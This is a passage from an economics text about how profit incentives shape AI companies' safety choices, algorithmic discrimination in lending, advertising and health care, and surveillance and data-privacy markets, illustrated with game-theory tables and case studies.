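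Some employees have acted against their financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over fears about AI's risks and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over similar fears, probably giving up millions. Owning shares therefore does not decide what every employee does. But when the most worried people leave, those who stay may be more comfortable with the company's direction.

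The chapter considers paying staff in shares, with the number of shares depending on safety. Whoever measured safety would then control employees' pay. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, but some harm might appear much later.

Anthropic's founders have largely ruled out the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe, because an outside bidder could not outvote their 50.1% of the votes. But their special share does not remove the pressure from employees who own stock or from the suppliers of computing power.

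### How competition can force a careful company's hand

Even a company with cautious directors has to consider what its rivals will do. Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model, and each can either test its model properly or rush the release. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
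| **A rushes** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If company B tests, company A earns $10 million by rushing and $8 million by testing. If B rushes, A earns $5 million by rushing and $3 million by testing. Rushing earns A an extra $2 million in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn $5 million. Each would have earned $8 million if both had tested, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

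Now suppose A's managers dislike releasing untested models and would give up $1 million to avoid it. They still rush, because testing costs them $2 million. If they would give up $3 million, they test, but then B earns $10 million while A earns $3 million, and B has more to spend on its next model. A's managers may also think that testing achieves little, because customers will use B's untested model instead. Competition can therefore lead a careful company to rush, or keep it small if it doesn't.

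*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the financial pressure on the leading AI developers. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and developers have to outpace their competitors to earn a return on that money.

The outcome changes if buyers pay more for tested models. With a premium of $3 million, A earns $11 million by testing when B tests and $6 million when B rushes, so testing is more profitable than rushing in both cases. Any premium above $2 million is enough, and competition then pushes both companies towards safety. This works only if buyers can tell which models the companies have tested, and they often cannot.

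A rule that fines either company more than $2 million for releasing an untested model makes testing the better choice for both, provided the regulator can detect violations. Neither company has to trust the other, and each can support the rule out of self-interest, since both earn more when both test. A company's call for regulation is therefore poor evidence that it puts safety ahead of profit.

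A promise alone changes nothing in the table, because each company still earns more by breaking it. Promises work better when the same rivals compete repeatedly. Suppose the two companies release a model every year, and each would respond to the other's rushed release by rushing its own from then on. A company that breaks the agreement gains $2 million once and loses $3 million in every later year. Both will keep the agreement as long as they value a dollar next year at 40 cents or more today. The agreement breaks down if one release could win the market permanently, or if neither company can see what the other has tested.

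Antitrust law may forbid such agreements in any case, because rivals who agree to slow down resemble a cartel that restricts output to keep prices high. In the table, an agreement to test raises the companies' combined profit from $10 million to $16 million, so a court could not tell from the profits alone whether the agreement was a safety pact or a cartel. It is a safety pact if the harm it prevents is worth more to the public than the faster or cheaper products the public gives up.

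On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. OpenAI representatives have also told reporters that they discussed a pause with companies including Anthropic and Google (Associated Press, via ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

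### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

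Anthropic's filing supports part of the accusation. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also warned in the filing that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, so the abandoned commitments could soon have mattered.

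A company that cared only about profit would have abandoned a promise to pause alone, because its rivals could get ahead while it tested. But a company that cared about safety might do the same if it thought that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. The February decision is strong evidence that competition limits what Anthropic will give up, but weaker evidence about why its leaders made the choice.

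Precautions that a company takes alone and at its own expense reveal more about its priorities. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Anyone can download the model, so Moonshot cannot remove those abilities after release. Moonshot gave up some performance that security firms might have paid for, but the sacrifice was modest, since the previous model had scored only 33%. A company that cares only about profit will also take a precaution that costs it little.

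OpenAI said in September that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Pausing loses time in the race with competitors, but OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares and had reason to look careful. In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that OpenAI expected new safety requirements to slow its releases. Withholding a model gives up sales, but it may still be the profitable choice if the model is too hard to control for customers to rely on. The company can also use the model for its own research in the meantime.

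Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is harder to reconcile with Lévesque's finding that financial interest wins every time. The Intercept (2026) obtained contract documents showing that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed deals with the department in July 2025, so Anthropic was not refusing all military work. The company says it resisted two uses of its models, surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* recounts, and the company began to look for a compromise. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's structures may shape how they respond to such contracts. If so, legal structure has some influence after all. Anthropic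 may also have hoped to please its staff and other customers, but it risked losing a powerful client.

Some critics treat the companies' warnings about AI as a sales technique. They argue that a product that could threaten humanity sounds powerful, and that talk of distant catastrophe can distract from present harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligent AI. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety. Researchers who have no AI products to sell are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of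 control at 10% or higher.

This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to raise money, but it doesn't show how his company will act when safety is expensive, and Alexander's own history of OpenAI gives some reason for doubt. In 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of AI developers to avert a race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei led the faction that put safety first, but he usually lost to Brockman, who led the faction that put the business first.

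## Discrimination: when unequal treatment pays

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that prejudice costs an employer money, so competition should gradually eliminate it. His argument holds for some kinds of discrimination, which gives AI companies and their customers a financial reason to remove those kinds from their software. In other cases unequal treatment raises profit, even though nobody involved is prejudiced.

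### What prejudice costs an employer

Suppose workers from groups A and B are equally productive, and each adds $60,000 a year to a company's revenue. Most employers dislike hiring from group B, so its members can find work only at $45,000, while members of group A earn $50,000. A prejudiced company that employs 100 people from group A makes $1 million a year before other costs. A rival that employs 100 people from group B makes $1.5 million. The rival can use the extra $500,000 to cut prices or hire more staff, and as more companies compete for workers from group B, those workers' wages rise towards $50,000.

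In this example, prejudice costs the employer money even without a lawsuit or boycott. But competition can be slow to reduce discrimination, or stop before eliminating it. It needs enough employers who don't share the prejudice and have the money to expand, and a company with little competition can afford to give up $500,000 a year. If customers are also prejudiced and prefer to deal with staff from group A, hiring from group B loses sales, which gives the employer a profit motive to discriminate.

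An employer also has to notice what it is losing, which is hard because it never sees how well the people it rejected would have done the job. If a résumé-screening program wrongly marks down good applicants from group B, the employer loses money, as Becker would predict, but may never find out.

### When group averages are profitable

In the early 1970s the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described statistical discrimination, in which an unprejudiced employer uses an applicant's group to fill gaps in what it knows about the individual. A simple version of Phelps's model is

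predicted output = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r measures how reliable the score is, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The employer relies only on the group average when r is 0 and ignores it when r is 1.

Suppose the score estimates an applicant's annual output in thousands of dollars. Group A averages 70, group B averages 60, the groups are the same size, and employing someone costs 73. One applicant from each group scores 80.

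| | Prediction when r = 0.6 | Prediction when r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant from group A | 76 | 79 |
| Applicant from group B | 72 | 78 |
| Either applicant, if the employer ignores groups | 74 | 78.5 |

When r is 0.6, the employer hires the applicant from group A and rejects the one from group B, even though they have the same score. An employer who ignored groups would hire both and lose an average of $1,000 on each such hire from group B. As long as the group averages are accurate, the employer who discriminates has a competitive advantage.

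American law generally forbids employers from using race or sex this way, even when the averages are accurate. But a model can produce much the same result by using addresses or schools, as Ted's résumé program did in Korinek and Balwit's example.

Better information reduces the problem. When r is 0.9, the employer hires both applicants. More information also helps when one group's scores are less reliable, for example because its members have short credit histories. If both groups averaged 70 but r were 0.6 for group A and 0.2 for group B, applicants who scored 80 would again have predictions of 76 in group A and 72 in group B. A lender with better data on group B could make money from good borrowers whom its rivals turn away. This is one of the strongest arguments for using AI in lending, and it relies on the profit motive.

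Arrow pointed out that the averages may result from discrimination. If employers expect little of group B and reward its members less for their skills, fewer of them will pay for training. The group's average output then falls, which makes the employers' expectation correct. No single employer can profit by abandoning an accurate belief, so competition does not break the cycle.

### Mortgages and the 40% figure

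Most lending data make it hard to tell whether a lender charges a borrower more because of her race or because of her risk of default. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) get around this by studying American mortgages that are guaranteed or insured against default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which are government-sponsored companies, guarantee many of these loans and set their charges for default risk mainly by credit score and by the size of the loan relative to the house's value. The guarantor takes the loss on a default, so two borrowers who match on both measures present the lender with the same default risk. If the lender charges one of them more interest, it isn't doing so to protect itself against default.

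Bartlett and colleagues find that Black and Latino borrowers pay significantly more than other borrowers of equal risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimate that this costs these borrowers more than $450 million a year. Most of that money is extra revenue for lenders or brokers, so they gain directly from unequal treatment. One possible explanation is that some borrowers collect fewer quotes, perhaps because fewer lenders operate near them. Lenders can charge these borrowers more without losing their business, and can identify them as easily with software as through a loan officer.

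People often cite this research for the claim that algorithmic lenders discriminate 40% less than traditional ones. That figure comes from a working paper, and the results changed from version to version:

| Version | Online, algorithmic ("fintech") lenders compared with others |
|---|---|
| March 2018 draft | Both charged non-white borrowers 0.08% more interest on loans to buy a home |
| Later working paper | Fintech lenders discriminated 40% less |
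| Published article, 2022 | Similar gaps on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans; smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration |

On a $300,000 loan, an extra 0.08% is $240 a year. In the 2018 draft, Bartlett and colleagues calculated that this was about 14% of a lender's average profit margin per loan. The Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, insures mortgages mostly for borrowers with small deposits or weaker credit. In the published article, fintech lenders had smaller gaps on these loans for mortgages issued between 2009 and 2015, and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The published results are more reliable than the draft's, and they don't support a single percentage for how much smaller fintech lenders' gaps were. Replacing the loan officer with software seems to have helped some borrowers and made little difference to others.

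Other studies also disagree. The MReport, a mortgage trade publication, describes a paper that matched similar borrowers and found that fintech lenders gave Black and Hispanic borrowers terms statistically indistinguishable from everyone else's. Jensen, in *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending*, quotes Stan Veuger, an American Enterprise Institute economist who co-wrote research with a similar conclusion, as saying that competition from fintech lenders may also be changing how traditional lenders behave, as Becker predicted. But *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending*, a 2025 comparison of banks, fintech lenders and credit unions, finds that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently received worse terms between 2018 and 2023. It uses data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public version of those data has no credit scores, so differences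 in credit history could explain part of the gap.

### An advertisement that women rarely saw

In Becker's example, the group facing discrimination is cheap to hire, so a company that wants to save money seeks it out. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) studies a case in which the disadvantaged group is more expensive to reach.

The researchers worked with a small website that gives information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The site ran the same Facebook advertisement, "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to men and women aged 18 and over. It offered at most 20 cents a click, and later raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where the advertisement had reached too few people.

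Facebook showed the advertisement to over 20% more men than women. The gap was not a response to women's lack of interest, because women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often, at a rate of 0.167% against 0.131% for men. The pattern held in every age group:

| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 747,000 | 650,000 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
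| 25–34 | 663,000 | 496,000 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,000 | 284,000 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 308,000 | 225,000 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 210,000 | 176,000 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,000 | 153,000 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Lambrecht and Tucker then tested other explanations. Women used Facebook more actively than men, which suggests they were not harder to find there. The gap was no larger in countries where fewer women had jobs or schooling, or where the World Bank rated equality between the sexes lower, which suggests the software had not picked up local prejudice about women's work. The gap was also about the same in rich and poor countries.

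The remaining explanation was price. Each time someone opens a page, Facebook holds an automatic auction among advertisers who want to appear on it. Facebook's recommended bid averaged 45 cents per click, and it was about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The premium was largest for ages 25 to 44, where the gap in showings was also large. In Lambrecht and Tucker's data from an online retailer of household goods, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket after clicking, which gives such a retailer good reason to pay more to reach them.

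Suppose the careers site bids 20 cents for everyone, and the retailer bids 25 cents for women and 15 cents for men. If price alone decides the auction, men see the careers ad and women see the retailer's. This could also explain why the careers site paid almost exactly the same for a click from either sex, about 12 cents, since it would have won auctions for women only when the price was low.

Women miss the engineering advertisement even though the careers site wants to reach them and the retailer isn't trying to keep them out of engineering. The auction software is designed to get value for money, and competition makes the problem worse because each additional advertiser who wants female customers raises the price of reaching them. Facebook bears very little of the harm, since it sells the space to a higher bidder and a woman who never saw the advertisement has no reason to complain.

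The careers site could have tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for women and men. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the advertisements because its anti-discrimination rules, based on federal employment law, did not allow job-related advertisements to exclude either sex. Publishing the code would also have helped little, since an inspector would have found only a program that keeps advertisers' costs down.

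The evidence on price is good but indirect. Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe Facebook's auction directly, and they call their explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive". They found the same imbalance in smaller American tests on Google's advertising network, Instagram and Twitter. On Instagram, however, men clicked more often than women, so the software may have responded to clicks as well as prices. The data also don't cover what people did after clicking, so nobody knows how many women would have chosen a different career if more of them had seen the ad.

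### Predicting cost in place of illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to decide which patients should get extra help, such as visits from specialist nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

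The software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year and used that as a proxy for health needs, in order to find the patients with the greatest needs. At one large academic hospital, patients scoring in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra help, and doctors were asked to consider their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The software did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But it badly understated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients. At the threshold for automatic help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of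 the health system, and worse treatment by doctors. A program that predicts spending accurately will therefore rate under-treated patients as healthier than they are.

To estimate the size of the effect, they replaced the healthiest White patients who qualified automatically with sicker Black patients from just below the threshold, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Black patients' share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% is the share of places that would go to Black patients, not the share of all Black patients who would get extra help.

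The simulation also shows a larger improvement than a hospital could get just by changing what the software predicts. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's own records, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model that predicted conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

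Once the vendor learned of the bias, it confirmed the problem in records of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, according to Chicago Booth Review. This version cut the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth Review. The researchers measured bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains. The trial shows that a much less biased version was feasible, but not that the product was corrected in every hospital. The researchers later offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health software.

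A vendor selling to insurers had a commercial reason to predict cost, since the programmes were partly meant to save money. But cost was also convenient, because every insurance claim records it, while illness has no single agreed measure. Predicting cost was an industry habit too. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading programs, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools, which is difficult to explain by profit alone. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, offers another hypothesis, that the people who ran such systems did not understand them well enough to question them.

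Convenience and habit seem to best explain the choice of proxy, but the profit motive better explains why the mistake lasted. The vendor's customers were hospitals and insurers, who checked whether the product predicted cost, and it did. The patients who lost out weren't customers and couldn't see their scores. The vendor bore almost none of the harm until outsiders obtained the data, and it then helped develop a fix that would have been possible all along.

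### How much accuracy a lender must risk

Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess applicants for personal loans, gave outsiders an unusually close look at its software. The software uses information that most lenders ignore, including where applicants studied, and Upstart says this lets it approve people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that lenders like Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges more than similar borrowers. Five senators wrote to the company. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the firm's final report.

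Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment so that colleges where one racial minority predominates would not rank lower on average.

Relman Colfax first looked for close proxies, meaning variables that help the model mainly because they reveal a person's race or another protected trait. It found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. It tested variables individually, so it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless ones into a proxy.

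Relman Colfax did find gaps in approvals for Black applicants. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 55% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.82. The firm treated a ratio below 0.90 as a gap large enough to justify searching for a less discriminatory alternative. It found a model that would probably have met Upstart's needs with a smaller gap, but Upstart had updated its own model by the time the analysis was complete. The firm therefore recommended a procedure for judging future alternatives. Upstart accepted the procedure except for its test of whether an alternative is accurate enough.

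The disagreement is partly about statistics. Suppose the current model scores 80 on a measure of accuracy, but chance variation in the data means its true performance could be from 79 to 81. An alternative with a smaller racial gap scores 79.4. Under Relman Colfax's approach, the alternative is acceptable because 79.4 is within the current model's range.

Upstart would compare the two models directly, testing both on the same applicants, so an unusual batch tends to raise or lower both scores together. The difference between the scores can therefore be much more certain than either score alone. If the alternative is worse by 0.6, give or take 0.2, Upstart can be confident that it is less accurate.

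Both calculations can be correct because they measure different things. Upstart's shows whether the alternative is worse, and Relman Colfax's is meant to show whether the difference would matter in practice. Stephen Hayes, who led the firm's work, told American Banker (*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, 2024) that lenders who think half a percentage point decides whether they make a profit are "probably kidding" themselves. Some lenders set a limit in advance on how far a model's performance may fall, and accept any less discriminatory alternative that stays within it. A lender that tolerates a 5% drop between a model's development and its later use, for example, would have trouble arguing that a smaller drop is unacceptable when it reduces a racial gap.

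Upstart replies that its business differs from a bank's because it depends on banks and investors to fund the loans, and they are very sensitive to errors in predicting default and early repayment. The evidence was mixed. Relman Colfax found that an alternative model was almost indistinguishable from Upstart's at predicting default alone. It expected such a model to benefit Upstart financially in direct ways, but also to affect the lenders and investors in ways that could eventually hurt the company.

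This matters because developers tune a model to score as high as possible on one measure of accuracy, so nearly any alternative will score slightly lower. Relman Colfax warns that a lender allowed to reject every lower-scoring model will "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory one, however elaborate its testing. Upstart says its stricter standard can still reduce gaps substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

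Upstart's model may still be fairer than what it replaced. The company told American Banker that it approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model would, at interest rates 36% lower. Zest AI, another supplier of lending software, said its product had raised approvals of Black applicants by 41% without increasing risk. These are the companies' own figures, and they compare AI with older methods. They fit the earlier argument that better data makes it profitable to lend to people other lenders overlook. But a model that improves on the old method can still leave a gap that a slightly different model would narrow.

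### Why lenders rarely search unasked

The precaution test explains why a lender might not look for that slightly different model. Suppose the search costs $200,000, the better model would reduce the lender's profit by $800,000, and the change would be worth $10 million to applicants overall. The lender's total cost is $1 million, so a lender that cares only about profit will make the change if failing to do so would cost it more than 10% of the applicants' loss.

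Without outside pressure, the returned share is probably far lower than that. A rejected applicant knows that the lender turned her down, but not that another model would have approved her. She may borrow elsewhere on worse terms. If she sues, she normally has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, which requires access to the lender's model and data. A lender that searches for an alternative may also create evidence against itself if it finds a better model and doesn't use it. Upstart is one of the few companies that have opened their models and paid for the work, and it did so after pressure from campaigners and senators.

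The main legal reason to search was the risk of liability for disparate impact, and American regulators have now removed much of that risk. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a rule published in April 2026 by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending. Under the rule, which took effect on 21 July, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer recognises disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

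A close proxy for race might still be unlawful under this approach, but Relman Colfax found no such proxy in Upstart's model. It did find a gap that a different model could probably have reduced, but the regulator no longer treats that as a violation. The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one as another way to reach underserved borrowers.

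Lenders may still face some risk. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the law. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact. A cautious lender might keep searching in case the courts or a later government rejects the Bureau's reading, but the returned share for an ordinary personal loan has probably fallen.

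Employment law gives private plaintiffs a firmer basis for suing, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main statute on job discrimination in 1991. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was liable as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 she gave other applicants aged 40 and over preliminary permission to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

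Who is liable matters because many employers use the same product. In Becker's account, a worker whom one company wrongly rejects can go to a rival that judges her fairly, and the rival profits from hiring her. If both companies screen applicants with the same software, the rival is likely to make the same mistake. Each employer loses one good applicant among many and may never notice, but she may be turned down for every job she applies for. Making the vendor liable would make the company best placed to fix the software pay for those separate losses.

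## Surveillance, data collection and privacy

People may never learn that a company has collected their personal data, and they may never have used its products. The company then has little reason to consider their loss of privacy. Some critics argue that taking such data has become a main source of profit for the largest internet companies.

### Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff developed the best-known version of this argument, largely from the history of Google. At first Google used records of people's searches and clicks to improve its search results, spelling correction and translation. Users supplied the data and got a better service in return. In Zuboff's account this changed in about 2002, when Google found that the same records could help predict which advertisements a person would click on. Zuboff (2020) describes the business that followed, which she calls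 surveillance capitalism, in roughly these steps:

1. A company records what people do and uses some of the data to improve its service.
2. It keeps data beyond what the service needs, which Zuboff calls "behavioral surplus".
3. Software turns the surplus into predictions, such as the chance that a user will click on an advertisement.
4. The company sells those predictions to other businesses.
5. Competition to make better predictions pushes companies to collect more data, then more kinds of data, and finally to influence what people do, because behaviour is easiest to predict when the company has helped to bring it about.

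When a woman searches for "knee pain after running" and clicks on the third result, Google can use the click to move that page up the list, which helps the next person who searches. It can also keep the search to predict whether she will click on an advertisement for knee supports. Only the second use draws on the surplus. People may not realise how much they reveal, for example through whether they use exclamation marks or how strong the colours are in their photos, which are both examples Zuboff gives in *Caveat Usor*.

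Zuboff's main examples of the last step are the game Pokémon Go, which led players to shops that had paid to be destinations, and an experiment in which Facebook raised voter turnout by changing messages in millions of people's feeds.

Advertisers are the paying customers in this business, so when users dislike the data collection, the company loses money only if they use the service less. Most users cannot see what the company has collected. Zuboff argues that this unequal knowledge gives companies unequal power over people.

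### Is the problem surveillance, monopoly or advertising?

Most of Zuboff's critics accept that companies collect data for profit, but doubt that surveillance is the main cause of the harm. Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, objects that Zuboff says little about monopoly. When Kapczynski was writing, Google handled 89% of American internet searches, and Google and Facebook had taken 63% of online advertising spending in 2017. A company with so few rivals can impose many kinds of bad terms, and heavy data collection may be just one of them. The writer Cory Doctorow also focuses on monopoly in his reply to Zuboff, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), and doubts that the companies are as good at manipulating people as they claim. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks surveillance and monopoly both matter (*Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*,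 2020).

Much of what Zuboff describes is also advertising, which has always tried to influence people. Kapczynski points to the most prominent study that found an effect from matching advertisements to people's personalities. The matching produced about one extra purchase for every 7,700 people targeted. Even that estimate may be too high, because the researchers did not assign people to advertisements at random.

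An effect this small can still be profitable, even though it is far from mind control. If each extra sale earns $40, the matching is worth about half a cent per person, or about $5 million across a billion people. A company can therefore have a good financial reason to collect intimate data even if the data gives it very little influence over each person, and people lose the same privacy whether or not the advertisement works.

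Monopoly doesn't fully explain the collection of personal data either. Small companies with no advertising business also make money from personal data, and there is an economic reason to expect too much data collection even in a competitive market.

### When one person's data reveals another's secrets

People often reveal information about others when they share their own. Someone who uploads her address book gives away her friends' phone numbers, and someone who takes a genetic test reveals a good deal about her brother. Economists call this effect on other people's privacy a data externality.

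Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a platform that buys data from its users, either with money or with free services. They measure a user's loss of privacy by how much the platform's guesses about her improve. If v is the value she puts on each unit of privacy, the lowest price she will accept for her data is

price = v × (what the platform knows if she shares − what it knows if she does not)

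The more other people's data has already revealed about her, the smaller the difference in brackets and the less she will ask for.

Suppose full information about either Ann or Ben is worth $5 to a platform. Losing all her privacy would cost Ann $1, while losing all of his would cost Ben $12. Ann's data reveals everything about her and 90% of the information about Ben. A platform that buys it gains $5 from what it learns about Ann and $4.50 from what it learns about Ben, or $9.50 in total. Ann will sell for $1. Ben loses $10.80 and gets nothing. The deal suits Ann and the platform, but the three together are $2.30 worse off.

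Ben has only 10% of his privacy left to protect, so he would now sell his data for $1.20. The remaining information is worth just 50 cents to the platform, which would not pay $1.20 for that alone. But suppose Ben's data also reveals 90% of what there is to know about Ann. If Ben sells, Ann has little left to protect either, and she will accept 10 cents instead of $1. By paying Ben $1.20, the platform gets another 50 cents' worth of information and saves 90 cents on Ann's data, so it buys from both.

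| What the platform buys | Platform | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ann's data only | +$8.50 | $0 | −$10.80 | −$2.30 |
| Both people's data | +$8.70 | −$0.90 | −$10.80 | −$3.00 |

Ann and Ben sold privacy worth $13 to them for $1.30, so anyone who saw only the prices would wrongly conclude that they hardly care about it. This result requires each to expect the other to sell, because neither would accept these prices if both expected the other to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can bring about whichever possible outcome suits it best.

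A rival platform might offer Ann more for her data, but neither the platform nor Ann would have a reason to pay for Ben's loss. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices or the excessive sharing, and can reduce welfare further. This weakens Doctorow's claim that monopoly is the central problem.

The harm in the model depends on people like Ben valuing their privacy highly. If losing all his privacy cost him less than about $9.40, the sale of Ann's data would leave the three better off overall. The market also works well if the data of the people who care most about privacy is uncorrelated with everyone else's. But in one of the paper's examples, with two groups of ten people, correlations of less than 0.2 between the groups are enough to make the data market harmful when one group values its privacy highly.

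Data externalities can also be beneficial, for example when one patient's records help doctors treat another. Many economists have argued that markets therefore produce too little data sharing. The model shows that markets can also produce too much, but it doesn't estimate how many people are in Ben's position or how much they lose.

In principle, a government could tax each sale according to the harm it does to others, but it would need to know how closely everyone's data is related and how much each person values privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest instead that a trusted intermediary could process Ann's data to remove what it reveals about Ben. A related technique lets outsiders analyse data without receiving a copy. In *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) report that four researchers used their system to study more than 80 million data points from LinkedIn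 and the video site Dailymotion without seeing the raw records. Wagh and colleagues are promoting their own system, but the trial suggests that some personal data can be used with much less exposure than is usual. A company that profits from detailed profiles has little reason to pay for such protection.

### Clearview AI and sixty billion faces

Clearview AI, an American start-up, copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to convert each face into numbers that describe its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software finds other pictures of the same person and provides links to the pages they came from. In a federal appeals court opinion, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Hamilton (2026) notes that a search can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion as well as their identity.

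Someone who has never posted a photo of herself can still be in Clearview's database because a friend posted one of her. She was never a customer, so she has no business to withdraw, and only the law can restrain the company. Legal action has been much more successful at limiting what Clearview sells than at making it pay.

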